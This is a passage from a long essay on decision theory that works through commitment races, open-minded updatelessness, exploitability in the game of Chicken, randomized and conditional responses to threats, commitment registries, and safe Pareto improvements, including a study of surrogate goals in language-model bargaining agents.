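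An agent that chooses its responses one at a time has another reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues imagine offering it a red and a green button twice, paying $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red and ends up with $5. They show that such an agent won't want to modify itself if it avoids traps of this kind and meets several other conditions. One is that it can judge how good its later choices will be as accurately as if it knew what they were. They call this assumption rather strong and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

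These theorems apply to agents with one fixed prior, so they don't cover Alice, who has one prior before the dare and another after it. If someone told her at the start that a dare would make her swerve, without telling her why, she would expect only to lose one point against the Normal types she knew about. Under her first prior, she would therefore want to remove the disposition to swerve. If she later settled on a p above 1/10, she would be glad she had kept it.

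Demski and colleagues are wary of letting the earlier prior settle what the agent does. They point out that an agent's beliefs can be almost anything before it has had time to think, so acting on what it would have committed to then is questionable. They would like the agent to behave as if it had updated unless it has a good reason not to.

They illustrate such a reason with a perfect predictor who tosses a coin whose bias is unknown. On heads, it asks you for $10, and on tails, it pays you $100 if you would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss that counts, you see some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what you would do after the tosses you actually saw, you should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and agree to pay if it is below 10/11. If the predictor considers what you would do after every possible run of practice tosses, you should ignore the ones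 you saw and pay. You should respond to information when the predictor takes it as given, and not otherwise.

By this standard, if a passenger had told Alice about Crazy types before the game, she should use that information, because a Normal type would take her awareness as given when predicting what she would do. In Macé and colleagues' game, the dare makes her aware of Crazy types, so a Normal type can decide whether she finds out.

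## What revision costs when counterparts foresee it

A Normal type can make Alice aware of Crazy types just by daring. If she then sets p above 1/10, she swerves, and the Normal type wins without being a Crazy type or claiming to be one.

### Exploitability

Macé and colleagues call this exploitation. In their definition, an agent is exploitable through awareness growth if its way of choosing policies allows the following, for some prior and some type of adversary:

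1. That type does best by making the agent aware of something new.
2. The policy that the agent then finds best gets less from that type than its old policy would have, judging both by the agent's new view of the game.

In Chicken, both conditions hold when p is above 1/10. A Normal type that foresees *dds* does best by daring, which makes Alice aware of Crazy types. She then gets −1 against this Normal type, whereas *ddd* would have got her 0.

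The second condition counts only the adversary who causes the discovery. At p = 0.5, under her revised prior, Alice's new policy is worth −1 and her old one −5, but she is still exploitable. The authors accept this, and told Dagon that their agent gives up value to exploiters with some probability but still maximises the right kind of expected value.

If Alice had known about both types from the start and had set p at 0.5, she would lose the same point to every Normal type. She wouldn't count as exploitable in this sense, because nobody made her aware of anything.

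### What a disposition to revise is worth

So far every Normal type has foreseen exactly what Alice would do. Suppose instead that a Normal type detects her disposition to revise with probability a, and otherwise takes her for firmly committed and swerves. Macé and colleagues don't work out this case, but the arithmetic is short. Revising still saves Alice nine points against a Crazy type, but it now loses her a point against a Normal type only if the Normal type has detected her disposition. Her average gain from revising is therefore

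9q − (1 − q)a,

where q is the actual share of Crazy types. This is above zero when q is greater than a/(9 + a).

| Chance that a Normal type detects the disposition (a) | Break-even q | Gain from revising if q = 0.02 | Gain from revising if q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.80 | +1.00 |
| 0.5 | about 0.053 | −0.31 | +1.40 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.18 | +1.80 |

With a = 1, this is the game against a perfect predictor. With a = 0, she loses nothing by being able to revise, so the ability is worth having if there are any Crazy types.

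Dagon came close to describing a case where a is below 1. In his last comment, he wrote that the model left out the possibility that a normal opponent would wrongly believe Alice was committed, when she would drop the commitment for a crazy opponent. This can't happen in the authors' game, where the predictor foresees her reply to a dare. It could easily happen between two human drivers, and there it counts against his claim that any mechanism for revoking gives up value, because a mechanism that no Normal type suspects gives up nothing.

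The formula also assumes that a firm Alice always looks firm. Suppose that, with probability b, a Normal type mistakes her for someone who would revise, and so dares and crashes. Holding then loses her an average of 10b points against Normal types. If b is above a/10, she does better to revise, whatever q is. Even if Normal types always detect a disposition to revise, mistaking a firm Alice for a reviser one time in ten cancels the whole advantage of holding against them.

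Other drivers may see Alice swerve. *Reputational Spillovers* (2026) models a bargainer who negotiates with two others at once, where any of the three might be a type that never concedes. If she concedes to one counterpart, the other learns for certain that she isn't such a type, so she has no reputation for stubbornness in the rest of their negotiation.

Suppose the same happens to Alice. Nobody suspects her until she first swerves, and after that every Normal type dares. Her first swerve saves nine points, but she gets −1 in each later game. If q is 0.02, she would have averaged −0.2 in those games by always holding, so she loses 0.8 per game. The swerve is just worth it with eleven games still to play, because she loses 8.8 points to save 9, but not with twelve, because she loses 9.6.

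Her reputation for revising could also attract more Normal types. Suppose she meets a hundred drivers a year, eleven of whom are Crazy types. Holding gets her −110 and revising gets her −100. But if her reputation attracts eleven additional Normal types, revising gets her −111, which is worse than holding. If twenty of the original hundred were Crazy types, holding would be better only if her reputation attracted more than a hundred additional Normal types.

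### An open-minded agent that nobody can exploit

Alice could avoid exploitation by being closed-minded, but Macé and colleagues also define a less drastic option, unexploitable open-minded updatelessness (UE-OMU). A UE-OMU agent revises as an ex-ante open-minded agent would, unless that would make it exploitable. In that case it accepts only the policies it found acceptable before its awareness grew.

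Suppose a union leader has committed to a strike on Monday, then discovers that Monday is a public holiday and the plant will be closed. The employer gains nothing if she moves the strike to Tuesday, so the unexploitable agent moves it, while the closed-minded agent still strikes on Monday. If she instead discovers that some employers would rather close the plant for good than pay, the unexploitable agent keeps its threat, because an ordinary employer could pose as one of these.

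In Chicken, this rule allows only the policy *ddd*. At p = 0.5, *ddd* has an expected value of −5 under Alice's revised prior, while a policy the rule forbids would have given her −1. So an agent can't always be both unexploitable and ex ante optimal. Roughly, the two aims conflict when an adversary can show the agent something that changes its mind in the adversary's favour, and this change hurts the agent in the cases where the adversary causes it but helps the agent on average across all cases.

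The paper chooses ex-ante optimality and says that UE-OMU puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. An extreme case supports this view. If 99 in 100 drivers were Crazy types, an unexploitable Alice would still hold, averaging −9.9 a game to avoid losing a single point to the remaining driver.

The rule does better near the threshold. At p = 0.11, holding is worth −1.1 and revising −1, so Alice expects to lose only 0.1 by holding. If her estimate of p is slightly too high, or if revising would attract newcomers, holding is the better choice. But under UE-OMU she would hold at any p, so the rule is right here only by luck. An agent that estimated a, q and the number of newcomers could hold in the close cases and revise in the extreme ones.

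### Whether the race starts again

Kokotajlo, who wrote the original essay on commitment races, doubted in the comments that open-mindedness would end them. He imagined every agent following the policy that would have been best by its reconstructed prior. These priors keep changing as the agents become aware of "crazy" strategies that others might use, so an agent can change others' priors on purpose by committing to a strategy that nobody has thought of. The others notice, revise their priors to include it, and conclude that they should have planned to accommodate it all along. Every agent then wants to be the one that others accommodate, so they race to commit again.

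He conceded that a reconstructed prior may be harder to influence than beliefs reached by ordinary updating. For instance, if Alice has already given Crazy types a probability of 0.05, another dare doesn't change her prior, so she doesn't swerve where an updating agent would. Kokotajlo found this plausible but wanted to see how much of the problem it solves.

How much it solves seems to depend on how the agent sets its priors. If Alice treats all types as equally likely, the first unforeseen dare raises p from 0 to 1/2 and she gives way. If she considers where drivers come from, she might give a newly discovered type of stubborn driver a probability of only 0.03, and hold. But three more such types at 0.03 each would bring the total to 0.12. To resist a counterpart who can keep inventing reasons never to yield, she has to estimate how many drivers never yield, whatever their reason, and then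 divide that figure among the reasons as she learns of them.

Kokotajlo also questioned whether anyone can cleanly separate the evidence that an updateless agent sets aside from the reasoning it keeps. Suppose that Alice, while driving, works out from what she already knew about the other driver's pride that he will never swerve. She should let this change her prior if it is awareness growth, but set it aside if she has only learned which of two known possibilities is true. Macé and colleagues replied with a similar case, in which an agent first thinks of a mathematical proposition and learns its proof at the same moment. Their approach requires the agent to work out what credence it would have given the proposition before learning the proof, and they admitted that we don't know how to assign such credences. They regard this as a difficulty for every theory that relies on priors over logical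 facts.

The authors asked Kokotajlo why he objected to the exploitation itself, since an agent aware of Crazy types from the start would have wanted to swerve, and Normal types would have taken advantage of that too. He answered that the same argument would excuse ordinary exploitation. Someone known to give in to threats will receive threats and give in to them, and she too would have wanted to give in had she known the threat was coming.

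The authors replied that they had meant awareness that Crazy types are possible, not certainty of facing a dare. They asked whether he thought an agent should never swerve, no matter how common it believed Crazy types to be. If he accepted that a fully aware agent should sometimes swerve, they didn't see why the same swerve was worse in an agent that became aware late.

This is a good answer as long as the mix of drivers stays fixed, but in a race the mix changes. Suppose 2% of drivers are Crazy types by nature. On a road where most people are known to be open-minded, another 18% throw out their steering wheels before they set off, because this usually wins. They don't look to see who is coming, so for Alice they are Crazy types too, and q is 0.2. She is right to revise, which gets her −1 instead of −2. On a road where most people are known to be closed-minded, the 18% keep their wheels,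 so q is 0.02 and Alice would hold and average −0.2.

The open-minded drivers on the first road make no mistakes. Each sets p accurately and chooses the better of the two policies, but the disposition they share leaves each of them 0.8 points a game worse off. The authors' calculation omits this loss because it takes q as given.

DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that updatelessness seems to solve the problem of commitments that fail to allow for basic contingencies, but doesn't remove an agent's incentive to limit how far its decisions depend on what others decide. That incentive leads agents to make incompatible demands. The 18% gain because nothing about Alice can affect what they do.

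### What counterparts choose to reveal

The remaining defence is that others have a reason to show an open-minded agent only things it would have wanted to know from the start. Economists have studied what people reveal to someone who doesn't know what she is missing, and their results give this claim little support.

In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, an economics professor hires a contractor to remodel her house. She hasn't thought of everything that could affect his costs, and he can tell her about some of it before she offers him a choice of contracts. If she has overlooked only contractors with higher costs than she imagined, every such contractor will tell her about the costs she missed, because otherwise she would offer nothing he could accept. If she has overlooked only contractors with lower costs, no contractor will tell her, even though she would want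 to know. Learning that lower-cost contractors exist would make every contractor look worse to her, and the low-cost ones profit from her ignorance.

The paper's review of earlier work describes other parties that disclose information selectively. In a model by Filiz-Ozbay, an insurer has an incentive to mention only some contingencies in a contract. In a model by Auster and Pavoni, an agent reveals only its extreme options to the less aware person who delegates a decision to it.

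Selective disclosure would hurt Alice in the earlier police example. She sets p at 0.2 if she thinks only of Crazy types, and at 0.01 if she also thinks of the police who remove them from the road. A Normal type gains by telling her about Crazy types but not about the police. The authors are right that she would have wanted to know about Crazy types, judging by the prior she holds after being told. But judging by the prior she would hold if she also knew about the police, learning about Crazy types lowered her expected payoff from −0.1 to −1.

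She can't easily guard against this by asking herself why the other driver has kept quiet. In ordinary models of disclosure, a buyer who knows that every seller has a quality rating assumes the worst of a seller who hides it. The best sellers publish their ratings, the next best follow to avoid being taken for bad ones, and so on down. As *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) explains, this process fails if the buyer has never heard of the ratings and doesn't change his beliefs when he sees none. He can't reason about why a seller might hide something he has no concept of, so sellers with below-average ratings are happy to leave him unaware of them.

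Playing more games may not help either. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) describes a game in which each of two players begins unaware of one of the other's actions. One player discovers the action she was missing and realises that the other is still unaware of one. According to the paper, unawareness can persist when no player has a reason to end it. After Alice starts to swerve, no Normal type has a reason to mention the police in later games.

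A counterpart could also make up a type. The contractor model rules this out because the contractor can name only kinds of contractor that exist, and Alice's game rules it out because the larger tree she comes to see is the true one. Outside these models, someone could tell Alice about a nonexistent sect of drivers who have sworn never to swerve. She would then be aware of a new possibility, but she needn't think it likely. With the authors' payoffs, the story changes her policy only if she gives the sect a probability of more than 1/10. With the textbook payoffs, the threshold is about 1/500, so the story might change her policy even if she thinks it unlikely.

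### Imitating a type that never yields

A Normal type that dares because Alice will swerve is imitating a Crazy type. Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000) provides the standard economic model of this behaviour. Two players divide a pie of size 1. Each is either rational or, with a small probability known to both, a type that always demands a fixed share and refuses anything less. A rational player starts by choosing one of these types to imitate. If the two demands add up to more than the pie, each player waits for the other to concede, and whoever concedes reveals that he is rational.

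The rate at which the players concede follows from what makes each of them willing to wait. Let player 1 demand α₁ and player 2 demand α₂, and let r₂ be the rate at which delay reduces the value of the pie to player 2. Player 2 can concede now and take 1 − α₁. If he waits, he loses value at the rate r₂(1 − α₁), but he gains α₁ + α₂ − 1 if player 1 concedes first. He is indifferent between conceding and waiting when player 1 concedes at the rate

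λ₁ = r₂(1 − α₁)/(α₁ + α₂ − 1).

The lecture notes *Bargaining and Reputation* (Levin, 2006) give formulas for a simplified version of the model. Suppose, for example, that both players demand 0.6 and lose value at a rate of 10% a week. Each then concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2 a week. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that player 1 really is immovable and a 1% chance that player 2 is.

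The longer a player goes without conceding, the more likely it is that he never will. For player 1, that probability rises from 5% to 14% after five weeks, 37% after ten and 100% after fifteen. Player 2's probability starts at 1% and would take about twenty-three weeks to reach 100%. In equilibrium both must reach 100% at the same moment, because a rational player concedes as soon as he is sure that the other won't. Player 2 therefore has to concede at the start with probability 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 0.8. That gives a rational player 1 an expected share of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and a rational player 2 gets only 0.4.

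In 94 of every 100 such negotiations, both players are only pretending to be irrational, yet the small chances that either really is irrational determine who does better. Abreu and Gul emphasise this effect. A small initial probability of irrationality can grow very large during bargaining, because rational players concede over time and irrational ones never do.

Imitating a tougher type can lower a player's payoff. If player 1 demands 0.9 instead of 0.6, with the same 5% chance of being immovable, his rate of concession falls to 0.02 a week and player 2's falls to 0.08. Player 1 would now take longer than player 2 to establish that he is immovable, so he has to concede at the start with a probability of about 84%. His expected payoff falls to 0.4.

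Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), in *Bargaining and reputation*, ran this model as a laboratory experiment with some stubborn types built in. Subjects imitated those types, broadly as the theory predicts. The researchers also found signs of a complementary kind of player, one who gave in from the opening demand.

Imitation is easier in Alice's game than in Abreu and Gul's, where imitators have to endure weeks of delay that reduces their payoff, without knowing whether the other side will give way. In Alice's game, a Normal type that foresees *dds* runs no risk when it dares, so every Normal type dares. With q at 0.02, about 98% of dares at a driver known to revise would come from Normal types, so a count of dares doesn't show how common Crazy types are.

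This problem applies to Dagon's claim that a crazy opponent is interchangeable with a normal one who committed first. He's right once Alice is at the wheel, because neither driver will yield by then, and against either one she gets −1 if she swerves and −10 if she doesn't. But when she compares policies ex ante, it matters why the normal driver committed.

Suppose 5% of drivers have thrown out their steering wheels regardless of who was coming, and another 10% because they foresaw that Alice would swerve. If she counts them all as Crazy types, q is 0.15, holding seems to be worth −1.5, and she revises. But the 10% would have kept their wheels if they had foreseen that she would hold. They are therefore Normal types under the paper's definition, so q is 0.05 and holding is worth −0.5. Dagon's equivalence is sound only for opponents who would have committed whatever Alice's policy was.

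### Learning and strategic advantage

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that open-mindedness leaves a deeper trade-off in place. In his view, an agent usually chooses better if it learns more, but if its choices depend on what it learns, others who can foresee or influence its learning gain some power over those choices. Demski, who had worked with Soto on related questions, took a more favourable view of open-mindedness in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*.

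He illustrated this with a coin bet like the one in *Understanding Trust*, but with a fair coin, a payment of $100 on heads, and a reward of $1,000 on tails for anyone who would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450. If the bet instead depends on whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even, an agent that expects the bet has a reason not to work out the digit, because it may refuse to pay once it knows it is on the losing side. The agent also has reasons to work it out, since the digit might be useful for something else.

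Soto argued that an agent does not solve the problem by learning everything and then deciding which information to act on. If the way it decides depends on what it has learned, others regain their power over it; otherwise, it is being updateless and makes no use of the information.

Many possible agents fall between never updating and always updating, acting on some kinds of information and ignoring others. An open-minded agent acts on new possibilities but ignores evidence about which of them is true. Soto sees the proposal as a way to explore which partial commitments look beneficial given current knowledge of game theory, not as an escape from the trade-off. He acknowledged that others were still debating whether it could do more.

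One objection to Soto is that information can't hurt an updateless agent, because it responds to whatever it learns as its past self would have wanted. This seems right for an agent whose prior never changes, such as an Alice who has always set p at 0.05 and holds after a dare. The objection doesn't apply to awareness growth, which changes the prior an agent judges policies by. Before her awareness grew, Alice had thought only of Normal types and would have wanted her later self to hold.

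One could also reply that open-mindedness can correct itself, but this doesn't remove the trade-off. If Alice knows of a specific reason why staying open-minded would harm her, she can compare the policies by her current prior and close her mind. If she knows of none, she has no grounds to expect harm. This seems to be sound advice, and she can use her estimates of q and a to choose between losing to Crazy types by holding and losing to Normal types by revising. But she can't avoid both losses while a Normal type's dare looks exactly like a Crazy type's.

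## Rules that revoke only sometimes

Alice can't avoid both losses entirely, but she can make them much smaller. So far she has either held after every unexpected dare or revised after every one. Dagon's claim was about *any* mechanism for revoking a commitment, which includes the many rules that would have her revise only some of the time.

### Rolling a die

Alice could respond to a dare at random, daring back with probability r and otherwise swerving. Macé and colleagues compare only pure policies, which involve no chance, so what follows is a hand calculation from their numbers. It assumes that the predictor foresees r but not the outcome of the draw, and that its payoffs mirror Alice's: 0 for winning, −1 for yielding and −10 for a crash.

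A Normal type that dares will crash with probability r and win otherwise, so its expected payoff is −10r. If it swerves, Alice dares and it gets −1. It therefore swerves whenever r is above 1/10. Against a Crazy type, Alice gets −10 with probability r and −1 otherwise, or −(1 + 9r) on average. As r falls towards 1/10, this approaches −1.9, so the whole policy is worth about −1.9q, where q is the actual share of Crazy types.

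| Alice's answer to a dare | Against a Normal type | Against a Crazy type | Average if q = 0.05 | Average if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Revise | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dare back just over one time in ten | 0 | about −1.9 | about −0.1 | about −0.95 |

The die beats holding if there are any Crazy types at all, and it beats revising until q reaches 1/1.9, or about 0.53.

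So "any" is wrong in this game, because Alice drops her commitment almost nine times in ten and still loses nothing to Normal types. A less certain threat does lead more drivers to dare, but only once r falls to 1/10. Above that, raising r deters nobody else and causes more crashes with Crazy types. This holds however bad the crash is. If each driver loses k points in a crash, Alice needs r just above 1/k, and she loses about 2 − 1/k points to each Crazy type, which is always less than two.

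The same arithmetic changes the paper's advice. Its definition of an ex-ante open-minded agent doesn't rule out using a die to decide whether to revise. If Alice has one, she should use it when p is between 0 and about 0.53, and revise outright only above that. Even at the paper's own p of 1/2, revising outright does worse than using the die, though only by 0.05. Using the die also stops her from being exploitable over that range, because a Normal type no longer gains by daring. Being unexploitable and being ex ante optimal then conflict only when p is above 0.53.

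The die also discourages drivers from throwing out their steering wheels before they set off. If everyone they meet dares back 11% of the time, drivers without wheels average −1.1, which is worse than the −1 they would get by keeping the wheel and swerving. On the road where this habit had raised q from 0.02 to 0.2, drivers would no longer benefit from it. With q back at 0.02, Alice averages about −0.04, compared with −0.2 from holding.

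All this holds only if the predictor can't foresee the draw. If it can, it dares exactly when Alice will swerve. She then gets −1 in nine out of ten games with Normal types, and at q = 0.5 she averages −1.4, which is worse than revising. Macé and colleagues told Dagon that their predictor can fully simulate Alice's policy, so she needs a source of randomness outside the simulation, such as a die rolled only after the dare.

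She also has to know how many points the other driver loses in a crash. If he loses only 5, she needs r above 1/5 to deter him. If she dares back only 11% of the time, every such driver dares, and she averages about −2 against them, twice what she would lose by revising. She can allow for some error at a fairly small loss. Daring back a quarter of the time deters both kinds of Normal type and loses her an average of 3.25 points against each Crazy one, which still beats revising as long as q is below about 0.31.

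She still needs to be able to commit herself, because Normal types will have swerved before she rolls the die. She will therefore know that she is facing a Crazy type, and about one time in ten the roll will require her to crash into it.

### Giving in without rewarding the threat

Mikhail Samin's LessWrong post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends a similar rule for threats in general. Samin takes the rule from *planecrash*, a work of online fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The rule is easiest to understand in the Ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division of $10 and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing.

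Suppose the second player thinks $5 each is fair, and the proposer offers her $4, keeping $6. She accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so he averages slightly less than the $5 he would get from a fair offer. If he offers her $1, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9. She gets something from most unfair offers, but a proposer who understands her rule has no reason to make one.

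In Samin's game of Chicken, the drivers can toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each. A driver who commits to daring gets 5 if the other swerves and −100 if they crash. The other driver should swerve 97% of the time, so the committed driver averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, slightly less than the coin toss gives.

Samin's driver asks for less than Alice, who uses her die to win every game against a Normal type. If Alice settled for a coin toss, worth −0.5 to each driver, she would only have to make daring worse than −0.5 for her opponent, which she could do by daring back slightly more than one time in twenty.

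Samin had written that you should treat a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other player, and ignore what is inside it. One objection concerned a boulder rolling towards your car. You would swerve for it, which gives other agents a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin answered that you should swerve for a boulder that came loose by itself, but not for one that somebody made because people swerve. This seems the right place to draw the line, but it means you can't ignore where a threat came from. That can be hard to tell, just as Alice has trouble telling why a driver threw out his steering wheel.

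Applying the rule also requires knowing the other side's payoffs. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about them not to give in at all. An agent that has just discovered a new type of counterpart may know almost as little, and following this advice against a Crazy type guarantees a crash.

Repeated offers complicate these rules. Suppose the second player refuses one unfair offer and accepts only fair ones after that. A commenter pointed out that the proposer can then open by demanding $9, which she accepts about half the time, and offer $5 if she refuses, for an average of $7. Samin suggested turning down every opening offer and explaining the rule to the proposer. But a counterpart may have an honest reason to improve his offer, such as an alternative to the deal that went worse than he expected, and the second player often can't tell this from a tactic.

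Players may also disagree about what is fair. If each thinks they deserve $6 of the $10, the proposer will offer $4, and the other will refuse slightly more than a third of the time, though neither is threatening anybody. One reader suspected that in complicated real negotiations this could be almost as bad as never giving in. The players could adjust their ideas of fairness after a refusal, but then each could gain by refusing.

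The most serious objection is that the threatener can reason the same way as his target. Each wants to fix a policy that the other will adapt to. Her rule deters him only if he takes it into account before he commits himself. If he doesn't, he is a Crazy type for her purposes, and rolling the die can at best reduce her average loss from 10 points to about 1.9.

### Swerving only for proof

Alice wouldn't need a die if she could tell the types apart. Suppose Crazy types can prove they are Crazy, Normal types can't fake the proof, and Alice swerves only when she sees it. Normal types foresee that she would hold, so they swerve and she gets 0. Crazy types show the proof, so she swerves and gets −1. Her average is −q, which is −0.05 at q = 0.05 and −0.5 at q = 0.5. This is better than all three policies in the table.

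The dare itself can't serve as the proof, since Normal types dare too once she is willing to swerve for it.

Some Crazy types won't supply any other proof. A driver who dares by mistake doesn't know that he has anything to prove, and one who enjoys crashing doesn't want to prevent it. If only 80% of Crazy types give proof and Alice holds against the rest, she loses an average of 2.8 points against each Crazy type, which is worse than using the die. If she instead swerves when a driver gives proof and rolls the die when he doesn't, her average loss falls to about 1.18.

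In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) examined what players can achieve when they can make both their commitments and their disclosures depend on each other's. Each player learns her own type and then submits a device, such as a computer program, that can respond to the other players' devices. The device determines whether her type is revealed and what action she takes. It can withhold her type but can't misreport it.

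They use the example of a war to show why a disclosure may need conditions. One country offers another a share of some territory, and they fight if the second country refuses. The first country doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover the one place where the second country is vulnerable to a sneak attack. If the second country is strong, it may therefore keep the inspectors out, receive an offer suited to a weak country, and refuse it, which leads to war. With a conditional device, the second country can let the inspectors in only if the first has bound itself not to exploit what they learn.

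DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a wide range of outcomes can be stable under these conditions, including every efficient one. An outcome must be feasible, and each player, knowing only her own type, must expect at least as much from it as the others could limit her to. The devices reveal their owners' types to matching devices and carry out the agreed plan. If one player submits a different device, the other players' devices punish her and reveal nothing to her.

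A stubborn driver could use such a device to reveal himself only to an Alice who is bound to swerve once he reveals himself. But the theorem shows only that this arrangement would be stable if both adopted it, and many others would be stable too, including some that are much better for one driver than the other. The model also draws the players' types at random from a prior they all share, so no player discovers a new type or decides to become one.

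If Alice swerves for anyone who can prove that he will dare, a Normal type does best to commit himself to daring by throwing out his steering wheel and showing her the empty column, because he then gets 0 instead of −1. If every Normal type does this, Alice is back to −1 in every game, just as if she always revised.

Alice needs proof that a driver would have committed himself whatever her policy was. An old oath would be better evidence of this than a missing wheel. Still, some people may swear oaths early, before they know whom they will meet, because they expect drivers like Alice to swerve for them. If 18% of drivers do this and q rises from 0.02 to 0.2, she averages −0.2, the same as she would have averaged by holding if q had stayed at 0.02. Unlike the die, a promise to swerve for proof makes being a Crazy type more attractive.

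### A waiting period

Dagon had raised much the same objection to an earlier proposal, *Boomerang*, which he linked to in his first comment on open-mindedness. *Boomerang* describes a driver who throws out her steering wheel, which then flies back and gives her one last chance to catch it.

The protocol needs a shared registry that records when each commitment was made, perhaps on a network like Ethereum or under an international body. It has three basic rules:

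1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed waiting period.
2. Before the period ends, its owner submits a sealed decision to keep or cancel it, and opens the decision afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so its owner has a strong reason not to tell her opponent.
3. The decision can depend on somebody else's decision only if that person's waiting period ended first.

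In the worked example, winning is worth 10, swerving against a dare −20 and a crash −100. Alice registers a commitment to dare one second into the game. Bob, who hasn't seen it, registers the same commitment a second later. Ordinarily they would crash. Here, Alice submits a sealed decision to keep her commitment, and Bob submits one to cancel his if she keeps hers. Her decision period ends first, so only Bob can make his decision depend on the other's. He swerves and loses 20 instead of 100.

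An optional fourth rule lets an earlier commitment depend on a later one if both owners allow it. Bob can use this rule to propose that both drivers stop, that he publicly call Alice the more daring of the two, and that he pay her one point. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would get −1 instead of −20.

Dagon objected that if Alice commits first, she would prefer a real commitment to one Bob might talk her out of, so she would make it somewhere else, for instance through a legal contract. He called a revocable commitment "a meaningless statement of intent" because, in his view, a commitment gets its power from the other player's knowledge that no strategy or discussion can change it.

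A defender of the protocol replied that Alice doesn't give up her advantage. Bob can't force her to cancel, and he knows that her decision will be fixed while he can still change his. Bob is the one who benefits from being able to revoke, since he committed only because he hadn't heard about her commitment. Dagon said that this delay in the news and the side payments were critical departures from the standard problem.

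Both seem right about different parts of this. Given the delay, Bob's power to revoke saves him 80 points and loses Alice nothing, so it is another exception to "any mechanism". But nobody has to use the registry, and the proposal's author conceded that it might be too easy to commit elsewhere. A driver could also cheat within the registry by announcing his decision and paying a reliable agent to seal it for him, or by continuing to dare in second place until he has a reputation for it.

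The protocol doesn't help Alice much if Bob is a Crazy type. She commits first, keeps her commitment because she expects him to back down, and crashes. But the waiting period gives her time to think of Crazy types before she is bound. At q = 0.5, with perfect prediction and no die, she averages −1 if she thinks of them in time and −5 if she doesn't. A delay that gives her a 60% chance of thinking of them in time would therefore raise her average from −5 to −2.6. If she thinks of them only after the period ends, she is as bound by her commitment as a closed-minded agent.

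### Making the crash cheaper

Crazy types hurt Alice because she loses ten points in a crash. If she loses k points instead, holding is worth −kq and revising is still worth −1, so revising is better than holding only when q is above 1/k.

| Cost of a crash to Alice (k) | Revising is better when q exceeds | Holding if q = 0.05 | Holding if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.25 | −2.5 |
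| 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −1 |

When k is 2, she also loses at most one point a game by wrongly holding, instead of nine, so it matters much less whether she has the right p. The other driver must still lose more than a point in a crash, or a Normal type would rather crash than yield.

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced a more careful way to reduce the damage, called a safe Pareto improvement. It is an agreement that leaves every player at least as well off, however they would have played the original game. The drivers in Chicken don't have to agree on who would have won, which matters because each may expect the other to swerve and so see nothing to gain from a coin toss.

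*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the example of a version of Chicken in which the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and himself 0. He always does better by swerving, so he would never choose to concede, but he can promise to. Instead of driving at each other, the drivers each write "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper, after committing to an outcome for each combination.

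| What they choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs with the slips of paper |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second swerves and the first gives him three points, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 8 and 0. If both write "dare", a random draw makes them crash five times in twelve and both swerve the rest of the time, for an average of −2 each.

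Every payoff v in the original game has become 0.5v + 2.5, which changes the scale but not the incentives. In either game, a driver should dare if he thinks the other driver's chance of daring is below 1/6. We can therefore expect the drivers to choose as they would have on the road, and neither ends up worse off.

Simply lowering k, Alice's loss from a crash, is different because it makes her more willing to hold. At q = 0.2, she revises when k = 10, and a Normal type wins. When k = 2, she holds, and the Normal type has to yield. A Normal type that foresaw this would refuse to help lower k. To get its agreement, Alice may have to keep acting as if k were still 10, and benefit from the reduction only in games where a crash happens. At q = 0.05, she holds in either case, and her average loss falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

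In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to produce this sort of behaviour in AI systems. Their example is a business owner who lets an AI agent bargain for him. A rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. The owner can give his agent a surrogate goal, which is to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent is just as likely to give in. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, the owner is unharmed.

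They tested language models on 101 scenarios to see whether the models would respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. Simply instructing a model to adopt the goal worked much less well than fine-tuning it or having it first translate the new threat into the ordinary one. This is some evidence that people can give an agent such a goal, but the rival also has to believe that the agent has it. If she thinks it is a ruse, she will threaten the advertisements instead. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* argues that the owner is then no worse off than before, because his agent still responds to the old threat in the same way.

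*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a version for agents that bargain through computer programs. Two of its authors also proposed open-mindedness. The programs first compute what they would ordinarily do. If that would be wasteful for both sides, they switch to an outcome that is better for both, as long as both programs are built to do so.

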